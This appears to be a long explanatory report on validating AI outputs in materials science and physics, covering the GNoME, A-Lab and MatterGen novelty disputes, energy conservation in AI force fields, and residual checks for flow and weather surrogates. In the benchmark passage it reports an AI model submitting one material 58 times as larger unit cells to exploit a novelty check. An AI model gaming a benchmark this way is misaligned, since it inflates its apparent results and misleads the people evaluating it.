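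The stable arrangement of atoms is the one with the lowest value of E − TS, where E is energy, T is temperature and S is entropy. At absolute zero, that is the arrangement with the lowest energy. At higher temperatures, entropy favors random mixing over an ordered pattern. For equal amounts of two elements, the entropy of mixing lowers E − TS by kT ln 2 per shared site, where k is the Boltzmann constant, or 0.06 eV at 1,000 kelvin. An ordered pattern that saves much less energy per site than this won't be stable at that temperature.

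This assumption was central to the dispute over Google DeepMind's GNoME. GNoME predicted 2.2 million structures that were below the hull of crystals known at the time. Many of these competed with one another for stability, and about 381,000 remained on the hull once it was updated to include them. In 2023 the developers described this as a tenfold expansion in the number of stable materials known to humanity.

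Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined samples of the predictions and found no strikingly new compounds. They picked ten entries at random from the database of stable structures and matched all ten to known structure types. Many entries put nearly identical elements on separate sites. In TbSmSeO₂, for example, terbium and samarium have the same charge and almost the same size, so they would almost certainly mix at random, giving the same structure as a known lanthanum compound. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in tiny quantities.

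Some entries also had improbable charges. In TbSmF₃₀, the fluorines would contribute −30 and the two metals only about +6. This formula would fail a charge check, but it passed the hull calculation. Cheetham and Seshadri suggest that compounds like this may appear because the energy of a gas such as fluorine is difficult to calculate.

They also credited GNoME with producing believable overall compositions and said its underlying approach was sound. Google DeepMind did not drop its claim. In slides for an industry conference, Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, still listed more than 400,000 new stable inorganic materials.

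Song and colleagues later tested the criticism about order. One of their eight rules allows at most two-thirds of the atoms in a cell to occupy sites unrelated by symmetry, and 40.6% of 5,000 sampled GNoME crystals broke it. For 23 of these, the team used DFT to calculate the energy of every distinct arrangement of the similar elements. Rearranging them typically changed the energy by only 0.0001 eV per atom, compared with 0.036 eV per atom in ten experimental crystals. In 18 of the 23, the elements would mix below room temperature. This supports the critics' explanation. A disordered version of such a crystal may still be stable, but it may already be known.

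### The A-Lab's new compounds

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make crystals that earlier calculations had predicted. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

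Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. They judged about two-thirds to be known disordered versions of the ordered compounds the lab had set out to make. The lab had chosen targets listed in the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystals, but missing from a database of measured ones. The Materials Project contains no crystals with mixed sites, so an ordered version of a known disordered crystal could look new. X-rays can't always distinguish the two versions, because elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter them in similar ways.

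In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that the training data had included by mistake. After re-analysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive.

The correction settles the question of novelty largely in the critics' favour, but the two teams still disagree about how many targets the lab made, partly because they counted different things. As Song and colleagues note, the lab accepted partly disordered products as successes, while Leeman and colleagues treated most of the disordered products as known materials.

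### MatterGen's tantalum-chromium oxide

A similar dispute followed in 2025, when the developers of MatterGen, a crystal generator from Microsoft, reported making one of its proposals, TaCr₂O₆. The product was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing sites in a ratio of one to two. The developers acknowledged that disorder is a problem for AI-generated crystals but presented the compound as new.

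Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argued that the compound MatterGen proposed was essentially TaCrO₄, which chemists first reported in 1971 as a disordered compound with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. The known compound was in the data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty. The two published descriptions placed the atoms differently, but rotating one by 90° made the structures match.

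Juelsholt also re-analysed the developers' X-ray data and estimated that 43% of the metal atoms were tantalum, about midway between the 33% that MatterGen predicted and the 50% in the known compound. The original analysis had distorted the estimate by assuming that the atoms did not move, which is physically impossible. Juelsholt cautions that the new figure might also be wrong, because the developers did not describe their instrument.

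With the usual charges of +5 for tantalum and +3 for chromium, the known compound TaCrO₄ balances exactly (5 + 3 − 8 = 0), but TaCr₂O₆ has a net charge of −1. A permissive check would still accept TaCr₂O₆ by giving both metals the less common charge of +4.

Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen proposed, so the developers could call it new in a narrow sense. Juelsholt replies that a program can propose endless new ratios of the same two metals, and that a new ratio matters only if the resulting material is useful. MatterGen's compound was meant to resist compression, but the known one resists it slightly better. Juelsholt found no other published MatterGen proposals that were already known, except some iron-based oxides that the developers had suspected were disordered.

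### Balancing the charges first

*Enhancing Materials Discovery with Valence Constrained Design in Generative Modeling*, a preprint by Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025), describes CrysVCD, a system from MIT that applies the charge rule before it generates a structure. A language model first writes a formula as a list of ions, such as one Zr⁴⁺ and two O²⁻, and a program keeps only lists whose charges add up to zero. A second model then arranges the atoms. Writing a formula takes four or five steps and arranging the atoms takes about 1,000, so rejecting unbalanced formulas early saves a lot of computing. The method can also handle magnetite, because it lists Fe²⁺ and Fe³⁺ as separate ions.

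The team next trained CrysVCD on examples of its own stable and unstable crystals. More than 85% of the crystals it then generated were within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, and the share without imaginary frequencies rose from 49% to 68%. When the journal version came out in August 2026, *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (Winn, 2026) gave that share as nearly 70%.

These results are predictions from an AI force field called MatterSim, not measurements of real materials. MatterSim also labelled the training examples as stable or unstable. If it overestimates the stability of some kinds of crystal, CrysVCD could learn to produce more of them and score higher. Independent DFT calculations on a sample of the crystals would show how much of the improvement is real.

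A structure generator can also enforce charge balance as it builds a material. *OxiGen* (2026) chooses the atoms, their charges and their positions together, allowing only sets of charges that add up to zero.

Mastej and colleagues instead used the charge rule as a reward for an existing generator. A pass-or-fail reward did not help, because most formulas already passed. A graded reward for common oxidation states raised the share of metastable crystals from 33% to 43%, but the crystals became less varied and fewer were new.

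### Five hundred candidates, one plausible recipe

A crystal can pass every computational check and still be impossible to make with current methods. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* (2026) tasks AI agents with finding materials that carry heat away from computer chips without conducting electricity. A candidate must have no imaginary frequencies and reach set values for heat conduction, stiffness and electrical behaviour. The published criteria do not mention energy above the hull.

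Seven language models found more than 500 candidates that met the criteria. The models also had to write a recipe for making each material, and only one recipe was plausible. Graders judged 81% of the recipes from GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the test, and 96% of those from Claude Opus 5 too flawed for an expert to try.

An expert might find a way to make others of the 500 materials, so this result does not show that only one can exist. The company Discovered Materials designed the benchmark, ran the tests and is now trying to make the one candidate in its own laboratory. A language model graded the recipes using criteria from human experts, who also reviewed its grading.

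The company also found a weakness in its novelty check. Two unit cells side by side describe the same crystal as one, but the program treated the larger cell as a new material. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by building larger and larger cells.

### Checking the databases

The same charge rules can reveal errors in the data used to train AI models. Metal-organic frameworks are porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms or clusters. Researchers search databases of these crystals for materials that could capture carbon dioxide or store gas, and train models on the same databases.

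*Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Chung and Lah, 2026) reviews MOSAEC, a program that calculates the oxidation state of every metal atom in a framework and flags impossible values. White and colleagues, who developed it, ran it on 1.9 million structures from 14 databases and found error rates above 40% in most of the databases. They also re-examined the best candidates from eight earlier searches and found that 52% were chemically invalid. An error can make a framework look unusually good. For example, a missing ion leaves extra space in which a simulation can store gas.

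One database entry gives yttrium a charge of +7, although its normal charge is +3. X-rays detect hydrogen poorly, and the entry lacks the four hydrogen atoms of two water molecules attached to the metal. Each missing hydrogen would have contributed +1, so the program assigns the missing +4 to the yttrium. In another entry, software meant to remove leftover solvent also removed positive ions, which made zinc appear to be +3 instead of +2.

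These errors can spread because developers build hypothetical frameworks from pieces of measured ones. A piece with missing hydrogens can end up in thousands of new structures, and a generative model trained on those structures may reproduce the fault, much as the valence table for GEOM-Drugs came to include atoms from broken molecules.

MOSAEC's results matched manual inspection for 96% of 14,796 structures, but it can miss frameworks whose only fault is distorted geometry. Rule-based checks also reject some valid frameworks. They flagged Cu-BTC, one of the best-known frameworks, because its copper atoms have an unusual arrangement of neighbours. MOFClassifier, a model trained on valid frameworks instead of built on fixed rules, classified Cu-BTC as valid.

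Some errors in crystal databases are deliberate. Song and colleagues describe at least 70 published crystal structures in which someone had relabeled the elements in genuine X-ray data. The team imitated this by swapping positive ions in 69 real crystals without moving any atoms. Standard tests based on the atoms' positions caught 19 of the swaps, and the team's rules, which also use each ion's size and charge, caught 62.

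## Do AI force fields conserve energy, and does it matter if they do not?

The AI force fields that estimate a crystal's energy above the hull can also predict the force on each atom. Chemists use these forces to simulate how atoms move, for example when water diffuses or an enzyme changes shape. The total energy of an isolated group of atoms can't change, but in simulations with some popular force fields it rises steadily.

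### From forces to motion

A molecular dynamics simulation starts with the position and velocity of every atom. At each step, the program calculates the forces, uses Newton's second law to update the velocities, and moves the atoms. One step usually covers about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps. Quantum calculations are too slow to supply the forces for most of these simulations, so chemists use AI force fields.

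A conservative force field predicts one number, the potential energy E of the whole arrangement of atoms, and calculates the forces as the negative gradient of E. The force on each atom then points in the direction that lowers E fastest. A direct force field instead predicts the forces as a separate output.

The gradient guarantees energy conservation. For an atom of mass m moving along a line, the total energy is ½mv² + E(x), and it changes at the rate

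v·ma + v·(dE/dx)

Under Newton's law, ma = F, and under the gradient rule, dE/dx = −F. Kinetic energy therefore changes at the rate vF and potential energy at the rate −vF. These rates cancel, so energy conservation is a hard constraint, apart from small errors due to the finite time step. In a direct force field, which does not derive its forces from an energy, nothing makes the two rates cancel. Hamiltonian neural networks, which a later section covers, apply a similar idea to the gradient rule in other mechanical systems.

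### Energy from a closed loop

Suppose a force field in two dimensions predicts

F = (−x − 0.1y, −y + 0.1x)

Without the 0.1 terms, this is the force of a spring that pulls a particle back to the origin. The table shows the work the force does as the particle moves anticlockwise around a square.

| Side of the square | Spring alone | With the 0.1 terms |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
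| (1, 0) to (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| (1, 1) to (0, 1) | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| (0, 1) to (0, 0) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | 0 | +0.2 |

The particle returns to its starting point with 0.2 units of extra energy that has no physical source. It would lose 0.2 units going clockwise, but the gains and losses don't cancel in a simulation because anticlockwise motion speeds up and clockwise motion dies away. The energy therefore eventually grows from almost any start.

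A program can also detect the fault at a single point. If the forces came from an energy function, Fₓ would change with y at the same rate as F_y changes with x. In the example above, the rates are −0.1 and +0.1. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2024) measures this mismatch on a scale from 0, for a conservative force field, to 1, for one with no conservative part. The example scores about 0.1. Four direct models scored between 0.004 and 0.032 on liquid water.

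The team also tried a loop test, rotating and deforming one water molecule, then returning it to its original position. Conservative models did no net work. Orb-v2, a general-purpose direct model from the company Orbital Materials, did 15 millielectronvolts (meV) of work, and PET-NC, a direct model the team had trained on water, did 132 meV. The typical thermal energy (kT) at room temperature is about 26 meV. The team prefers to measure energy drift because the result of a loop test depends on the loop, and Orb-v2 did better than PET-NC on this loop but much worse in an actual simulation.

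### Low force errors, failed simulations

Developers used to compare force fields mainly by average force error on test structures. In *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) also ran simulations and measured how long each one ran before the structure moved far outside its realistic range. These are some of their results for water.

| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Stable time, out of 500 picoseconds |
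|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 |
| GemNet-dT (direct) | 1.3 | 7 |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 |

GemNet-T had the lowest force error, but its simulation soon failed. A model with a low average error can still predict a few extreme forces for unusual arrangements of atoms, and one of these can make a simulation fail. SphereNet had the highest error and its simulation ran to the end, but the simulated water had the wrong structure and diffused at the wrong rate.

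GemNet-T failed even though it conserves energy. In simulations of a small peptide, however, it completed all six runs, while GemNet-dT, a version that predicts forces directly, completed none despite a slightly lower force error. This suggests that conserving energy helps, but five other conservative models also completed none. For a solid lithium conductor held at constant temperature, both versions of GemNet were stable, and the direct one was 2.6 times faster.

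### Water that heats itself

Bigi and colleagues trained conservative and direct versions of the same model, PET, on the same water data. In simulations of isolated water, the conservative version kept a steady temperature. The direct version, PET-NC, heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond, fast enough to bring it from room temperature to its boiling point in about ten picoseconds. Orb-v2 heated it roughly ten times faster. Orb-v2 also heated graphene, amorphous carbon and aluminium, while two conservative models stayed stable.

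Most simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that holds the temperature steady by adjusting the atoms' velocities. Defenders of direct forces argue that the thermostat can remove the surplus heat. The team tested two kinds of thermostat.

With a weak local thermostat, which adjusts each atom separately, water simulated with Orb-v2 was 51 degrees too hot. A strong one reduced the excess to 0.4 degrees, but in tests with PET, a thermostat that strong slowed diffusion about fivefold. A simulation then has to run much longer to sample the same range of arrangements, which cancels the speed advantage of predicting forces directly.

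A global thermostat rescales all the velocities together and disturbs the motion less. With Orb-v2, it kept the average temperature within about one degree of the 27 °C target, but the hydrogen atoms were at 63 °C and the oxygen atoms at −44 °C. In water at equilibrium, both should have the same temperature. A check of the average temperature alone would wrongly pass this simulation.

Direct forces can also hinder relaxation, in which a program moves a structure's atoms until the forces vanish, because they can keep pushing the atoms around a loop. Under a strict stopping rule, Orb-v2 relaxed 1% of a set of small organic molecules, compared with 94% for the conservative model MACE. The gap was much smaller for PET, whose direct version relaxed 52% of liquid-water samples and whose conservative version relaxed 58%.

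### Combining the two kinds of force

Calculating the gradient typically makes a simulation two to three times slower. To avoid most of this slowdown, Bigi and colleagues trained one model to predict both an energy and direct forces. The simulation uses the direct forces at every step. At every eighth step, it also calculates the conservative forces and applies the difference, multiplied by eight, as a correction.

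| Method | Time relative to direct forces |
|---|---|
| Direct forces only | 1.00 |
| Correction every 16 steps | 1.04 |
| Correction every 8 steps | 1.18 |
| Conservative forces at every step | 1.92 |

Correcting every 8 steps gave almost the same results as using conservative forces throughout, but correcting every 16 steps made the simulation unstable. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) extends the method to any neural-network force field and adds a way to rewind the simulation if the two sets of forces disagree.

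Direct forces can also speed up training. The team first trained a model on direct forces, then fine-tuned its energy output, and reached the accuracy of a conservative model in about a third of the usual time. Meta trained the small and medium versions of its general-purpose force field this way (*UMA*, 2025).

### The case for direct forces

Orbital Materials released both kinds of model in its next generation. *Orb-v3* (Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues, 2025) compares the models' speed on 1,000 atoms and their error in predicting how well crystals conduct heat. This prediction depends on how the forces change when atoms move slightly. The error ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 2.

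| Orb-v3 version | Steps per second | Heat-conduction error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 20 neighbours per atom | 216.5 | 0.472 |
| Direct, no neighbour limit | 125.0 | 0.575 |
| Conservative, 20 neighbours per atom | 41.2 | 0.413 |
| Conservative, no neighbour limit | 28.1 | 0.216 |

The direct versions are three to eight times faster than the conservative ones and far more accurate than Orb-v2, whose error was 1.732. Rhodes and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose force field does not have to be conservative. They add that most experimental quantities come from simulations at constant temperature or pressure, where a thermostat can be used. As evidence, they used a direct model to simulate an enzyme in water, more than 20,000 atoms in all, for over 700 picoseconds, and the enzyme kept its shape.

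The enzyme result is encouraging, but that simulation used a local thermostat, and an enzyme can keep its shape while its atoms move at the wrong rates. For constant-energy simulations, the developers recommend the conservative model without a neighbour limit, which is the only one of the four that conserves energy.

More training data should reduce the problem, because the forces in the data are conservative. However, *MLIP Arena* (2025), a benchmark of force fields, found that direct models drift more on structures unlike their training data, and that the drift moved simulations towards less and less familiar structures. Conservative models showed neither pattern.

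Developers can also gain speed by using a smaller conservative model, which still computes forces from the gradient of the energy. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) shows that simplifying one type of model can change its computing time more than a hundredfold, though the fastest versions are less accurate.

### Why a gradient is not enough

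Energy still drifts in simulations that use the conservative Orb-v3 model with a neighbour limit. For each atom, the model considers only the 20 nearest atoms. If a slight movement brings the 21st atom closer than the 20th, it replaces the 20th in the calculation and the predicted energy jumps. The forces don't account for this jump because they come from the energy's gradient, which gives only the slope on either side of it.

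In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) tested energy conservation in eSEN, a force field from Meta. They changed one design choice at a time and ran 81 constant-energy simulations of inorganic materials, each lasting 100 picoseconds.

| eSEN version | Force error (meV/Å) | Conserves energy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.96 | Yes |
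| Direct forces | 43.62 | No |
| Neighbour limit | 44.11 | No |
| Neighbours' influence does not fade smoothly with distance | 44.69 | No |

The force errors are nearly identical, so a developer who looked only at them would have no reason to prefer the standard version. But a neighbour limit need not cause drift. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) describes a model that conserved energy over 100 picoseconds once its developers made neighbours enter and leave the list smoothly.

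These faults can also affect the materials screening described in the previous section. EquiformerV2, a direct model, predicted which crystals are stable almost as well as eSEN, but its heat-conduction error was 1.771, compared with 0.170 for eSEN. In phonon calculations, a version of EquiformerV2 also gave false imaginary frequencies for well-known crystals, including silicon, caesium chloride and aluminium nitride, so a phonon filter based on it could reject real materials.

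By late 2026, many leading force fields computed forces from the gradient of the predicted energy. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) evaluated 64 models with 14 tests that need no quantum calculation for comparison. One test stretches a bond and compares the predicted force with the slope of the predicted energy, where a perfect match scores 1. The small eSEN model scored 0.99 in its conservative version and 0.01 in its direct version. Orb-v3 scored 0.82 in its conservative version and 0.21 in its direct version. Recent versions of UMA, PET and Equiformer that use the gradient all scored at least 0.99.

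Some tests fail to detect direct forces. For example, if a program runs a simulation forwards, reverses every velocity and runs it again, the atoms should return to their starting positions. Direct models usually pass this test because the standard method of moving the atoms is reversible for any force that depends only on their positions.

### Other cheap tests

The forces on an isolated molecule must add up to zero, or the molecule would start moving by itself. MACE Web Interface's *Scientific Validation* describes a program that runs this check, rejects structures with atoms closer than 0.4 Å, and flags extreme forces. A developer can make a model pass the net-force check without improving it much. *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* (2026) reports that Orb-v3's direct versions subtract the average force from every atom after each prediction. The total force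 is then correct, but the forces on individual atoms may still be wrong, as in the earlier example of the three tanks.

Rotating a molecule should leave its energy unchanged and rotate its forces with it. Some models have this symmetry built in, while others, including Orb and PET, have to learn it from rotated examples. When Hänseroth and Dreßler tested models for this symmetry, Orb-v3 and PET scored close to zero, although the scoring is strict. Bigi and colleagues consider rotation errors less serious than non-conservative forces, because developers can easily measure and correct them.

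Smoothness tests pull two atoms apart and check for sudden jumps in the energy or reversals of the force. The energy should fall to a single minimum and then rise smoothly. At very short distances, the atoms should repel strongly. Training data contain few such arrangements, so a model may predict a false attraction that makes atoms collapse. *MLIP Arena* tests for this by compressing simulated materials to 500 gigapascals, about five million times atmospheric pressure. Orb-v2 and many other early models could not sustain these simulations. Orb-v3 includes a fixed formula for short-range repulsion.

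### Conserving the wrong energy

The derivation at the start of this section works for any smooth energy function, even a badly wrong one. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested the Lennard-Jones potential, the simple two-particle formula discussed earlier, on structures made of elements such as carbon and silicon. It scored 0.99 overall, higher than all 64 AI models. But it depends only on the distances between pairs of atoms, so it can't describe the preferred bond angles that give diamond and silicon their structures.

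The ranking of AI models also shows that a more consistent model can be less accurate. MACE-MPA-0 had the best overall score of the 64, 0.95, while the conservative Orb-v3 model without a neighbour limit scored 0.23, largely because it failed the rotation test. But in the comparison by Rhodes and colleagues, MACE-MPA-0's heat-conduction error was 0.412, almost twice Orb-v3's 0.216.

An energy-drift test uses the model's own energy, so it can miss a change in the true energy. In *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026) simulated a weight on a spring with a model that made the spring too soft (a stiffness of 1 instead of 1.18). From time to time, the program corrected the model's force to match the true one. Between corrections, the model conserved its own energy exactly, but the true energy had risen by 52% by the end of a run,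 averaged across 16 runs.

The true energy changes at a rate equal to the force error multiplied by the velocity in the direction of that error. An error at right angles to an atom's motion therefore doesn't change the true energy. In a simulation of lithium metal touching a battery electrolyte, Kang and colleagues started the same atoms moving in two different directions. One direction gave an 11.6% larger maximum force error than the other but changed the true energy by 36.1% less. Neither the size of the force errors nor the model's own energy drift is enough to show how much the true energy has changed.

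A model that fit its training data perfectly would still reproduce the errors of the quantum method used to generate them. Bigi and colleagues note that the method used for Orb-v2's training data makes liquid water far too ordered. A conservative model trained on the same data could run for nanoseconds without energy drift and still produce over-ordered water. To find the error, researchers would have to compare the simulation with measurements of real water or with a better quantum method.

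## Can conservation budgets expose a wrong flow, weather or climate simulation?

Surrogate models of air and water predict velocity, pressure and often temperature at thousands or millions of points. A program can test these predictions with a budget, which checks that the mass, energy or water in a region changes only by what crosses its boundary, plus any sources inside. It can also put the predicted values into the equations of motion at each point and measure the residual.

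For a fluid that can't be compressed, the mass equation in two dimensions is

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

where u is the horizontal velocity and v the vertical velocity. Take a square cell 1 metre wide. Fluid enters on the left at 2.0 m/s and leaves on the right at 2.3 m/s. If it also enters through the bottom at 0.5 m/s, it must leave through the top at 0.2 m/s. A surrogate that predicts 0.4 m/s at the top has a residual of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per second. A budget for a large region can miss this fault, because a surplus in one cell may cancel a deficit in another.

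### A pulse at the wrong speed

Suppose water flows along a channel at 1.0 m/s and carries a pulse of dye, and a surrogate model moves the pulse at 1.2 m/s without changing its shape. After 10 seconds, the predicted pulse has moved 12 metres instead of 10. The total amount of dye stays correct, so a mass budget for the whole channel doesn't detect the error.

The equation residual can catch this error. The concentration c should obey ∂c/∂t + 1.0·∂c/∂x = 0. The surrogate's pulse has the form f(x − 1.2t), so ∂c/∂t is −1.2f′ and ∂c/∂x is f′, where f′ is the slope of the pulse. The residual is −0.2f′, which is non-zero on the sides of the pulse.

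This works because the program has the true speed of the water. But many surrogates predict the velocity as well as the dye. If the surrogate predicts a wrong velocity of 1.2 m/s and moves the dye at that same speed, and the program uses that velocity in the dye equation, the residual is zero. The program then needs the momentum equation or a measured inflow to find the mistake.

### Zero residual from an empty channel

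A surrogate that predicts no dye anywhere, at any time, also satisfies the dye equation, because every term is zero. Its mass budget closes too, but the prediction is wrong because the channel contained dye at the start. A program can reject it only by testing the initial condition as well as the equation.

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position and time as input and returns the solution's value there. It is trained to reduce the residual of the governing equations at sample points, along with errors in the initial and boundary conditions. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) showed that PINNs can fail on fairly simple problems of flow, reaction and diffusion. The networks could represent the solutions, but the residual penalty made them very hard to train.

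*Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (2022) proposes that PINNs can fail when correct values don't spread from the initial condition and the boundaries into the interior during training. If points in the interior settle on zero first, they pull neighbouring points towards zero too. This is probably how a PINN got stuck with a low residual and a high error on the dye equation with a speed of 50. *ProPINN* (2025) uses the same equation to show why the residual alone can't supervise the interior. The residual is often high in a narrow band between the correct region and the empty one, so mapping it can reveal a failure that isn't apparent from the average.

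A PINN can also go wrong between the sample points. In *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026) construct functions that are zero at every tested point but rise to 1 in between, when the correct solution is zero everywhere. Adding more points doesn't help if the function gets steeper as they are added. They prove that limiting the steepness, together with other conditions, prevents this. For example, a function that is zero at points 0.01 apart and has a slope of at most 5 can't exceed 0.025 between them.

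### NVIDIA's guardrails

Before a prediction, the guardrails in NVIDIA's PhysicsNeMo software reduce the input shape to 22 numbers that describe its position, orientation, size and surface area. They compare these numbers with those of the training shapes and give the new shape a percentile for how unusual it is. With NVIDIA's example settings, they warn about shapes at or above the 99th percentile and reject those at or above the 99.9th. About one in a hundred training shapes would therefore trigger at least a warning.

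The numbers change when a shape moves or turns, so the screen can flag a familiar car that faces the wrong way. The screen is designed this way because a surrogate trained on cars in one position may do badly on cars in other positions. One NVIDIA model also has an internal guard that measures how far the model's representation of a shape is from those of its nearest training examples. The guard prints a warning but does not stop the prediction.

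After a prediction, the program calculates mass and momentum residuals throughout the flow. NVIDIA notes that high residuals in the wake behind a car, or where neighbouring layers of air move at very different speeds, often indicate that the model is uncertain. The user can also repeat the prediction with several saved versions of the model, or with different meshes of the same shape, and measure how much the answers vary at each point. Wide variation is a warning that the prediction may be wrong, but close agreement is weaker evidence that it is right, because models trained on the same data can share an error.

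### Do high residuals mean large errors?

Jabbary and Ghanavati (*NeuroForge*, 2026) compared residuals with true errors for surrogate models of airflow around wing sections. They ranked the predictions by residual and by error, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Surrogate | Flow | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
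| Transolver | Wing sections | 0.61 |
| Weaker grid-based model | Wing sections | 0.40 |
| MeshGraphNet | Wing sections | 0.85 |
| Grid-based model | Slow flow past circles, squares and diamonds | 0.77 |

MeshGraphNet's high score partly reflects the wide range of its errors, which makes them easier to rank. The weaker model's score fell to 0.31 for wing angles outside its training range, where a user would most need a warning. The residual was useful for a more extreme change. When a Transolver trained on wings predicted the flow around a cylinder, the residual far from the body was about seven times higher than for wings.

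Even a score of 0.61 can help a user decide which predictions to discard. Discarding the tenth of predictions with the highest residuals achieved about 67% of the improvement possible from discarding the tenth with the largest true errors. Adding the spread of five models raised this to 91%. The residual took about a millisecond to calculate, the prediction nearly four seconds, and the five models ten seconds.

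The residual was much worse at showing where in the flow a prediction was wrong. Within a single flow, the agreement between residual and error was about 0.2 from cell to cell and about 0.3 when averaged over larger patches. A pressure that is too high by the same amount everywhere leaves no residual, because the equations contain only differences in pressure.

### When the true flow fails

Programs usually estimate derivatives from values at neighbouring grid points, so even a correct solution can leave a residual. Suppose the concentration of a chemical falls along a pipe according to dc/dx + c = 0, whose exact solution is c = e⁻ˣ. At x = 0, the concentration is 1 and the true slope is −1. With grid points one unit apart, the program estimates the slope as (0.368 − 2.718)/2 = −1.175, which leaves a residual of −0.175. With points 0.1 apart, the residual is only −0.0017. If the concentration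 were zero everywhere, the residual would be zero at any grid spacing.

Jabbary and Ghanavati found that, in all 200 of their test flows, no upper limit on the residual could accept the reference simulation and reject a uniform wind that blew straight through the wing. On their grid of 128 by 128 points, the reference simulations had an average residual of 0.192, while the uniform wind had a residual of zero. Adding a penalty for air that moves at the wing's surface did not help, because the layer of air that the wing slows down is thinner than a grid cell.

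Large errors still tend to raise the residual well above this background level, so the residual can be used to rank predictions. When a prediction is nearly right, however, most of its residual is background. In one test, three rounds of a learned correction cut the squared velocity error from 3.92 to 2.29, while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.54. Comparing a prediction's residual with those of trusted simulations on the same grid is therefore better than expecting it to be zero.

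### From residuals to error bounds

To convert a residual into an error, a program needs a measure of how sensitive the equation is. The equations 10u = 20 and 0.01u = 0.02 both have the solution u = 2, but a residual of 0.01 means an error of 0.001 in the first and 1 in the second.

For some differential equations, mathematicians can calculate a similar limit on the sensitivity. *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (2025) uses such limits to bound the error of any approximation, including a neural network's. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) derives a bound for surrogates that holds if the equation is stable and the prediction is already close enough to the solution. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate certified bounds from the residual, initial and boundary errors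 without knowing the true solution. These guarantees are hard to extend to turbulent flow on a coarse grid, where even the correct answer has a nonzero residual.

Conformal prediction is a statistical alternative. Jabbary and Ghanavati measured errors relative to the spread between models in 100 cases with known answers. For pressure, about 90% of the errors were within 2.35 times the spread, so the program uses that range as the error band for new cases. When the team re-drew the calibration cases 20 times, the resulting bands contained the true pressure 89.9% of the time on average. The coverage guarantee applies only if new cases resemble the 100 used for calibration.

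*Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the residual to set the width of the band. For instance, a prediction with no residual might get a band of ±0.2 and one with a high residual ±0.6. Its developers withdrew an earlier version because a theorem about chains of models was false. Their counterexample is a model that returns 3 − x when the right answer is x. If the inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, its outputs have the right distribution even though almost every answer is wrong.

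In *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues calibrate the residual without known answers, which are hard to obtain. They run a surrogate on many inputs and find the range that contains, say, 90% of its residuals. A user can then send any prediction whose residual falls outside this range to a conventional solver. The researchers applied the method to models of plasma in fusion reactors. However, the guarantee covers the size of the residual, not the error in the solution, so a surrogate that always predicted an empty channel would have zero residual and pass.

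### Mass, water and energy in weather forecasts

AI weather models typically learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They predict the weather some hours ahead, then use that prediction as the input for the next step. Most have no built-in rule that conserves mass or energy. ERA5 does not conserve them exactly either, as *WIND* (2026) points out, because its makers repeatedly adjust the simulated atmosphere to fit new observations.

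In *PhysMetrics.Weather*, Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) therefore measured changes in water and energy relative to ERA5 in ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020. HRES is the European weather centre's physics-based model, and NeuralGCM combines a physics solver with neural networks. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast are purely learned. The figures are percentages per day over the full ten days.

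| Model | Dry air | Water | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.101 | −0.0101 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.018 | +0.0029 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.270 | −0.0175 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.185 | −0.0023 |

Over ten days, GraphCast gained almost 2% too much water and Pangu-Weather lost almost 3%. But HRES, which solves the equations of motion, also lost about 1% of its water, and its energy drifted four times faster than GraphCast's. Budget drift therefore does not reliably show which model solves the physical equations. NeuralGCM's dry-air score also needs careful interpretation, because the team calculated it using surface pressure from ERA5.

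### Smooth forecasts can look too balanced

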